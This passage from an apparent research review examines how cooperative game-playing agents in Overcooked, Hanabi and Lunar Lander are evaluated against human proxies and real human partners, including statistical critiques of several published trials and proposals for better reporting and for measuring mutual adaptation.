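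- It doesn't notice small changes in speed or tilt until they add up to a large enough proportion of the last value it noticed.

In an informal pilot study, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues each played ten games alone. Then 45 agents with these limits and 45 without them played the same ten starting positions. Simmons and colleagues described each player's style with 22 measurements, such as how long each key press lasted, and compared the groups using the *energy distance*:

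$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random players from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are random players from the other. The first term measures how much the groups differ, and the other two subtract the variation within each group. The distance is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

| Groups compared | Distance |
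|---|---|
| Two random halves of the human sample | 1.19 |
| People and agents with human limits | 4.12 |
| People and agents without limits | 7.41 |

The limits made the agents' play more human, but still measurably different from people's. In 95% of the random splits, the distance between the two halves of the human sample was between 0.57 and 3.03, so the limited agents' distance of 4.12 is still outside that range. Because the human sample is so small, the order of the two agent groups is more reliable than the exact distances.

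The limits made the agents more like people on some measures and less like them on others. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second, agents with limits 1.62 times and agents without limits 6.12 times. But people used neither control 45% of the time, which the agents without limits matched almost exactly, while the agents with limits were idle only 31% of the time. The agents with limits therefore acted too often, unlike the Overcooked clones, which acted too seldom. The agents with limits were also much quicker than people to correct a tilt, at 131 milliseconds compared with 286.

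Simmons and colleagues then used a pool of 45 limited partners to train agents to control the main engine. They compared these agents with others trained with equally large pools from population-based training or Fictitious Co-Play, and with agents that had learned jointly with one partner. The table shows the agents' average scores with unfamiliar partners.

| Training partners | New partners of the same kind | Partners of the other three kinds |
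|---|---|---|
| With human limits | 203.4 | 266.6 |
| Population-based training | 277.9 | 242.9 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 280.1 | 232.6 |
| One partner, both learning | 242.7 | 222.7 |

Only the agents trained with limited partners scored higher with other kinds of partner than with their own. Partners with human limits were the hardest for every agent to play with, which makes this result less impressive. When Simmons and colleagues compared agents on the same partners, of kinds neither had trained with, the agents trained with limited partners scored about the same as those from population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play, and beat only the jointly trained agents, by 27.5 points.

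The pilot measured how people play alone, and the cross-play tests involved no people. In a planned study, 100 people will play alone and with each of the four types of agent, so the researchers can check whether cross-play ranks the agents in the same order as play with human partners. The study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place when the paper appeared. Simmons and colleagues limit their claims to the first few games with a new partner, because people adapt as they gain experience.

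### Failures that an average score hides

Even with a good proxy, an average score can hide serious failures in rare situations. If an agent normally scores 200 points but gets stuck and scores nothing in 2% of games, its average falls only to 196. That difference could easily fall within the variation between training runs, but a person who encountered the problem would have a useless partner for the rest of the game.

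Knott and colleagues therefore borrowed the idea of *unit tests* from software engineering, where programmers check small parts of a program on cases with known answers. They recommend that designers look for unusual situations and partners, then write tests that check whether the agent responds reasonably to each. Their Overcooked tests, such as the one with an idle partner, revealed an improvement from varied starting positions that the average score with unfamiliar partners did not show. The tomato script of Yu and colleagues similarly exposed a weakness that pairings with clones had not revealed.

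Unit tests can only cover problems that a designer has thought of. The pass rate also depends on which tests the designer included, so the results for individual tests are more useful than the total.

Researchers could test proxies in the same way. In Overcooked, they could check whether a proxy steps aside for a cook carrying soup, or picks up a dish when a pot is ready. In Hanabi, they could check whether it responds to a finesse. The result of an overall comparison would hardly change if a proxy lost such a convention. In the wider Hanabi sample, plays made after a colour hint to a different card account for only about 1.6 of the 26.2 points in people's total convention gap.

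### What a proxy's builder should report

Readers can judge a score with a proxy much better if the builder publishes the following.

- The number of people and games, how the builder selected them, how much time players had for each move, and whether they had learned the same conventions.
- Every repair to the clone, such as forced random moves, deleted actions, a self-play starting point or later refinement. Where possible, the builder should repeat the main comparison without each repair.
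- How often people and the proxy take each type of action, and the proxy's prediction loss next to that of a model that ignores the situation.
- The proxy's score with its own copy and the scores of human pairs in the same setting. Similar scores are not enough on their own, because, as Yang and colleagues note, a model that had memorized its training games would reproduce their scores perfectly.
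- A measure of the difference between the proxy's play and people's, with the difference between two halves of the human sample as a yardstick.
- Results for rare but important behaviours, with the number of examples in the recordings.
- Each agent's score with several proxies, including some based on different people and some built by a different method. If the ranking changes from one proxy to another, a single average would be misleading.
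- The exact version of the game. According to *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games*, some versions of Overcooked let a cook start a soup before all the ingredients are in the pot, which makes it worthless. Earlier versions did not allow this mistake and were much easier, so two papers can use the same recordings and still report scores that aren't comparable.

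## Trials with human partners

A human proxy is useful for comparing agents only if it produces roughly the same ranking as human partners would. Researchers have checked this in several Overcooked trials, in which a person controls one cook and a trained agent controls the other. The same agent has mostly performed best with both proxies and people, but the size of its lead has matched less closely. In one trial, a large difference that appeared with people did not appear with the proxy.

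### The 2019 trial

Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one type of agent: self-play, population-based training (PBT) or clone-trained. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order, so practice affected all three groups alike.

The clone-trained agent scored higher than the self-play and PBT agents in three kitchens and about as high as the better of them in the other two. Its overall lead was significant over both self-play (p = .01) and PBT (p < .01). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the agents were equally good. In some kitchens, people also scored significantly higher with the clone-trained agent than with another person.

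These results leave out 41 games: 15 with PBT agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with clone-trained agents. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, the person seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking, for instance by getting in its way. The participants knew that their partner was a program, and Carroll and colleagues suspect that they wanted to find out when it would fail.

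With the uncooperative games included, the clone-trained agent still beat PBT (p < .01), but its lead over self-play was not quite significant at the .05 level (p = .06). The paper reports p < .01 for the overall difference between the three agents in this analysis, but its test statistic, F(2, 250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p-value of about .02.

It is reasonable to analyze the results with or without the games in which people blocked the agent on purpose. Those games reveal little about how the two would cook together, but people do test unfamiliar machines, and the researchers chose which games to drop after looking at them. The researchers dropped similar numbers for each agent, and the average scores were much the same with and without these games. Including them mainly made the scores more variable, so the evidence for a lead over self-play is moderate in both cases.

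### What a frozen proxy overstates

The clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learn how an agent behaves and adapt to it, which a frozen proxy can't do. This would help self-play agents most, because their behavior is more rigid.

Let $L$ be the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent, and let $g$ be the number of points people gain by adapting to each agent. If people otherwise played just like the proxy, then

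$$L_{\text{people}} = L_{\text{proxy}} - (g_{\text{self-play}} - g_{\text{clone-trained}}).$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the clone-trained agent leads the self-play agent by 80 points when each is paired with the proxy. If people gain 50 points by adapting to the self-play agent and only 10 by adapting to the clone-trained one, the lead with people is 40 points. Testing with the proxy would then make the benefit of training with a clone look twice as large as it is with people, and would underestimate how well a person would do with the self-play agent.

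The smaller lead could also have other causes. With people, the clone-trained agent could no longer exploit the quirks that the training clone shared with the proxy. The agents in the trial also differed slightly from those in the simulations, because Carroll and colleagues later improved the training settings and reran only the simulations.

The timing of the scores could help separate these explanations. If the cause is people adapting, the clone-trained agent should start with a large lead that shrinks during the game. If the cause is shared quirks or different training settings, its lead should be small from the beginning. Carroll and colleagues report only total scores for each game, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

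### Fictitious Co-Play with people

Strouse and colleagues had each person play with several kinds of agent, so that differences in skill between people would have less effect on the comparison. They recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. After a tutorial and a solo practice game, everyone played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, each of the four with a different agent. The order of kitchens and agents was random. The researchers do not mention excluding any games.

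Participants received \$4 plus 10 cents for each soup served, which gave them a reason to cook rather than test the agent. The average bonus was \$6.74, which equals about 3.4 soups per game.

Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent served significantly more soups than teams with the clone-trained agent, the self-play agent or an agent from a population of 32 that had trained together (p < .001 for each). The clone-trained agent beat the self-play agent but did not differ significantly from the population-trained one. Fictitious Co-Play again did much worse when it trained only with fully trained partners.

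All of these significant differences were in the same direction with the proxy. Their sizes are hard to compare because the paper plots the scores with people but doesn't give the numbers, and because the games with people were shorter.

The Fictitious Co-Play agent spent 35% of its time moving, and it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. Strouse and colleagues take this as a sign that it collided less with people. One participant said that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others got stuck until the person moved. Carroll and colleagues had noticed this behaviour in the ring-shaped corridor.

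### Practice with a generative model

A pool of frozen agents contains a fixed number of partners, while a *generative partner model* can produce new ones throughout training. In the model that Liang and colleagues built, one network infers a partner's hidden style, $z$, from a recorded game and another predicts the partner's actions. They learn together by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\left[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(q(z \mid \tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\right).$$

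Here $\tau$ is one player's recorded game, $q$ is the first network's estimate of which values of $z$ fit that game, and $p$ is the probability that the second network assigns to the player's next action, $a_t$, given the earlier part of the game, $\tau_{<t}$. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the values of $z$ close to a standard bell curve, so that a value drawn at random from that curve should produce a believable partner, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this term. A value between those of two recorded players should produce a partner with some of the habits of each.

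The recordings can come from people or from artificial agents. Human games are scarce, so in one version Liang and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 games between artificial agents, then adjusted it using a few dozen human games. They also centred the random draws of $z$ on the average value for the human games. This version is called the "human-adapted model" below.

The researchers tested nine kinds of agent, in random order, in one-minute games with 80 people from Prolific, and discarded data from anyone who failed an attention check. The games used two kitchens, Counter Circuit and a new version of it in which players could make onion or tomato soup and could ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. The table gives the average scores with people. "Direct" means that the agent practised with the pool itself or, for human games, with a clone.

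| Source of practice partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, generative model | Tomato kitchen, direct | Tomato kitchen, generative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play pool | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi pool | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy pool | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy pool and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

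The generative model scored higher in seven of the eight direct comparisons. The exception was in the tomato kitchen, where the model trained only on human games scored lower than the clone-trained agent, though not significantly. The model could not make up for a poor pool of partners. For example, none of the CoMeDi partners had learned to use tomatoes, so the agents trained with them or with a model of them did not learn to either.

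The best way to tell whether human data helped is to compare the last two generative models built on the maximum-entropy pool, one with human games and one without. Adding human games raised the score by 10.0 points in Counter Circuit and by 4.8 in the tomato kitchen. These gains are about 2.8 and 1.2 times their standard errors, so only the first is clear. Liang and colleagues tested the human-adapted agent only against agents trained without a generative model, so their tests don't separate the effect of the human data from that of the model.

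According to the paper's text, the human-adapted agent beat its strongest competitors by 60% and 43%. The scores in the table give leads of 20% over the agent trained directly with the maximum-entropy pool and 9% over the clone-trained agent, and the 9% lead is not significant (p = .43). Some of the published p-values are also implausibly small for a study of 80 people, with the lowest about $10^{-113}$. The analysis may have treated repeated scores from the same person as independent, which would make the standard errors too small as well.

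Retraining on a small set of human games can also do harm. In an earlier round of the study, Liang and colleagues used human games to retrain either the whole model or only the network that predicts actions. In Counter Circuit, the fully retrained model scored 91.8 points and the partly retrained one 82.8. In the tomato kitchen, where they had fewer human games, the scores were 34.1 and 103.8 respectively.

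In both kitchens, the clone-trained agent scored more than twice as much with people as Fictitious Co-Play did, the opposite of the 2021 result. Liang and colleagues built their pool from eight self-play agents instead of 32 and trained the final agent for 100 million steps instead of a billion. Their clones also learned from more human play. Pool size alone probably doesn't explain the reversal, since Strouse and colleagues' agent scored only 1.5 soups lower with the proxy when they used eight self-play agents. How two training methods rank with people evidently depends on how researchers carry them out and on the kitchen.

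Liang and colleagues left the clone-trained agent out of their main comparison with the proxy because they expected it to exploit the proxy's weaknesses. A separate test supports this decision. In Counter Circuit, the human-adapted agent learned faster but ended up no better with the proxy than the clone-trained agent, although it scored 38 points more than that agent with people.

### An agent that tracks its partner's strategy

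In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), Li, Shi and colleagues also trained an agent with a generative model, but gave the agent an explicit way to identify its partner's strategy. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) is a longer account of the same trial.

The researchers grouped the values of $z$ into $K$ clusters, each representing a strategy, and trained the agent to respond to each one. During a game, the agent gives cluster $c$ a weight $w_c$. When the partner acts, the loss $\ell_c$ is large if cluster $c$ made that action seem unlikely. The weights change in two steps:

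$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{-\eta \ell_k}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The first step moves weight towards the clusters that predicted the action well, at a speed set by $\eta$. The second shares a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all the clusters. The agent then plays its response to the cluster with the most weight.

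With the published value of $\alpha = 0.4$ and 11 clusters, no weight can fall below 3.6%, so the agent can quickly change its estimate if the partner changes strategy. When the researchers swapped one artificial partner for another halfway through a game, an agent without the second step kept responding to the old partner.

The trial had 119 participants from Prolific and Cloud Research. Each person was assigned one of three kitchens and played one four-minute game there with each of three agents: the new agent, one trained by Liang and colleagues' method, and one trained directly with the pool. Teams with the new agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of the others (p < .05). Participants also trusted the new agent more than the directly trained one and found the teamwork more fluent.

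The researchers removed games by inactive participants and survey answers from people who failed trap questions. Neither paper reports how many people remained, but the printed statistics allow an estimate. In a standard analysis of this design, the F-test's second degrees of freedom equal $2(n-3)$, where $n$ is the number of people. The printed values are 166 for the scores and 122 for the ratings, which implies 86 and 64 people. If so, the researchers excluded more than a quarter of participants from the score analysis and almost half from the rating analysis. Inactivity could depend on the agent, since a person may stop playing if the agent does all the work.

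The trial can't be used to check a human proxy, because the simulated tests used artificial partners with different preferences instead of clones. With those partners, the new agent came first in two of the trial's three kitchens, but in Forced Coordination it scored 57 points to the directly trained agent's 79. The papers combine the three kitchens in their statistical tests with people, so it isn't clear whether the new agent also scored lower in Forced Coordination with human partners.

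### New partners in new kitchens

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports a trial with 73 people from Prolific. They played 200-step games in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit with six kinds of agent, in random order. The agent trained with varied partners and varied kitchens had the highest average score with people, as it did with the proxies. The trial didn't include a clone-trained agent or a self-play agent trained in a single kitchen, so it adds no evidence on the comparison Carroll and colleagues made in 2019.

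The researchers also applied their classifier of partners' training stages to the agent's internal activity during games with people. The people the classifier labeled as late-stage partners reported the most experience with Overcooked. One short game therefore seems to be enough for the agent's internal activity to reflect something about a person's skill. The classifier can't show that this information improved the team's score.

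### Preferences that scores don't reveal

People can make up for a poor partner by doing more of the work, so two agents can earn the same score while one is much more tiresome to play with. For this reason, researchers also asked people about their partners in most of the trials.

In the 2021 trial, teams served similar numbers of soups with the clone-trained agent and the population-trained agent, but people clearly preferred the clone-trained agent (p = .003). They preferred Fictitious Co-Play to every other agent, though only narrowly to the clone-trained one (p = .047), even though Fictitious Co-Play had a much clearer lead in soups served. In Liang and colleagues' trial, people rated the agent trained directly with the CoMeDi pool highly in Counter Circuit, although several other agents scored far more points.

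Siu and colleagues (2021) found a similar mismatch in Hanabi. People preferred a rule-based partner to one that had learned the game, but their scores showed no matching difference. A proxy does not form preferences between partners, so a pairing test would have missed this result even if its scores were perfectly accurate.

### Comparing the rankings

The table compares the order of agents with human proxies to their order with people.

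| Agents compared | With proxies | With people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019: clone-trained and self-play | Clone-trained ahead | Clone-trained ahead by less (p = .01, or .06 with uncooperative games) | On the order, not the size |
| 2019: clone-trained and PBT | Clone-trained ahead | Clone-trained ahead by less | On the order, not the size |
| 2021: Fictitious Co-Play and clone-trained | Fictitious Co-Play ahead | Fictitious Co-Play ahead | Yes |
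| 2021: clone-trained and self-play | Clone-trained ahead | Clone-trained ahead | Yes |
| 2024: generative models of artificial pools and the pools themselves | Generative models ahead | Generative models ahead in all six comparisons, significantly in five | Yes |
| 2024: human-adapted and clone-trained, Counter Circuit | No final advantage for human-adapted | Human-adapted ahead by 38 points | No |
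| 2026: varied partners and kitchens against five other methods | Combined method first | Combined method first | On first place |
| 2025: strategy-tracking agent and two others | No human proxy | Strategy-tracking agent first | No comparison possible |
| 2021, Hanabi: rule-based and learned partners | No result for the rule-based partner | No difference in score to match people's preference | No comparison possible |

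In both the 2019 and 2024 studies, the clone-trained agent compared more favorably with its competitors when paired with the proxy than when paired with people. Quirks shared by the training clone and the proxy would produce this difference. Proxies seem safer for comparing agents that never trained with a clone, though only a few studies support this.

The agreement between results with proxies and results with people may also look stronger than it is, because researchers often choose agents for human trials by their results in simulation. Strouse and colleagues describe this as one purpose of their tests with artificial partners, including the proxy. An agent that does badly with a proxy but would work well with people may therefore never be tested with them.

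The planned 100-person study of Lunar Lander would be a useful check in a different game, although its simulated ranking comes from artificial partners instead of clones.

### Short games and slowed agents

The trials measure how well people cooperate with an agent they have barely played with. Most games lasted about a minute, and the longest lasted four. The participants were paid volunteers from online platforms, and about half of those in Liang and colleagues' study described themselves as Overcooked novices. Experienced players, or people who use the same agent every day, might rank the agents differently.

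In the latent-strategies trial, researchers also had to slow the agents to human speed. The game ran at ten steps per second, and an agent could act at every step, while people typically acted three or four times per second. Slowing the agents makes it harder for them to raise the score through speed alone, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* warns that it may also disrupt their long-term planning. The results don't show how people would cope with the same agents at full speed.

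The trials also covered few kitchens. The 2019 and 2021 trials used the same five designs, and the later ones used two or three each. Two of the later trials included Counter Circuit, where cooks can choose between several workable strategies. Large differences between agents in that kitchen may not carry over to kitchens where the division of work is obvious.

### Evidence that people and agents adapt to each other

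People appear to adapt to agents, as they did to the fixed delivery route in Cramped Room. One participant in the 2021 trial described partners that settled into a role and left the other role to the person, which seemed to work best. Another complained that some partners were too chaotic to adapt to.

Liang and colleagues found that people's scores rose over a session, which they describe as adaptation. But the partner changed from round to round, and many participants were new to the game, so much of the improvement may have come from learning Overcooked rather than adapting to a particular agent.

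Evidence of mutual adaptation would require the same person and the same agent to play together repeatedly, with the agent also learning from one game to the next. Researchers could give each person an identical copy of an agent, let every pair practise for the same number of games, and then reshuffle the pairs. If $a_i$ is the copy that practised with person $h_i$, the benefit of having practised together is

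$$C = \operatorname{average}_{i}\, J(h_i, a_i) - \operatorname{average}_{i \neq j}\, J(h_i, a_j).$$

Everyone has had the same amount of practice in both terms of the formula, so general improvement at the game cancels out. Suppose the pairs average 100 points in their first game, 160 after practice, and 130 after the reshuffle. Of the 60 points gained through practice, 30 would carry over to other partners and 30 would depend on the particular pair. The formula is the equivalent, for human pairs, of subtracting cross-play scores from self-play scores.

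A positive $C$ wouldn't prove that both sides had adapted, since an agent could learn to suit a person who never changed. To show that both had, researchers would also have to compare how each player acted in similar situations in the first and last games. If the agent can't learn between games, all the copies stay the same and $C$ is zero apart from chance, however much people adapt. Researchers could then test whether people had adapted by replacing the familiar agent with one from a separate training run that does equally well with new partners, and seeing whether the score drops.
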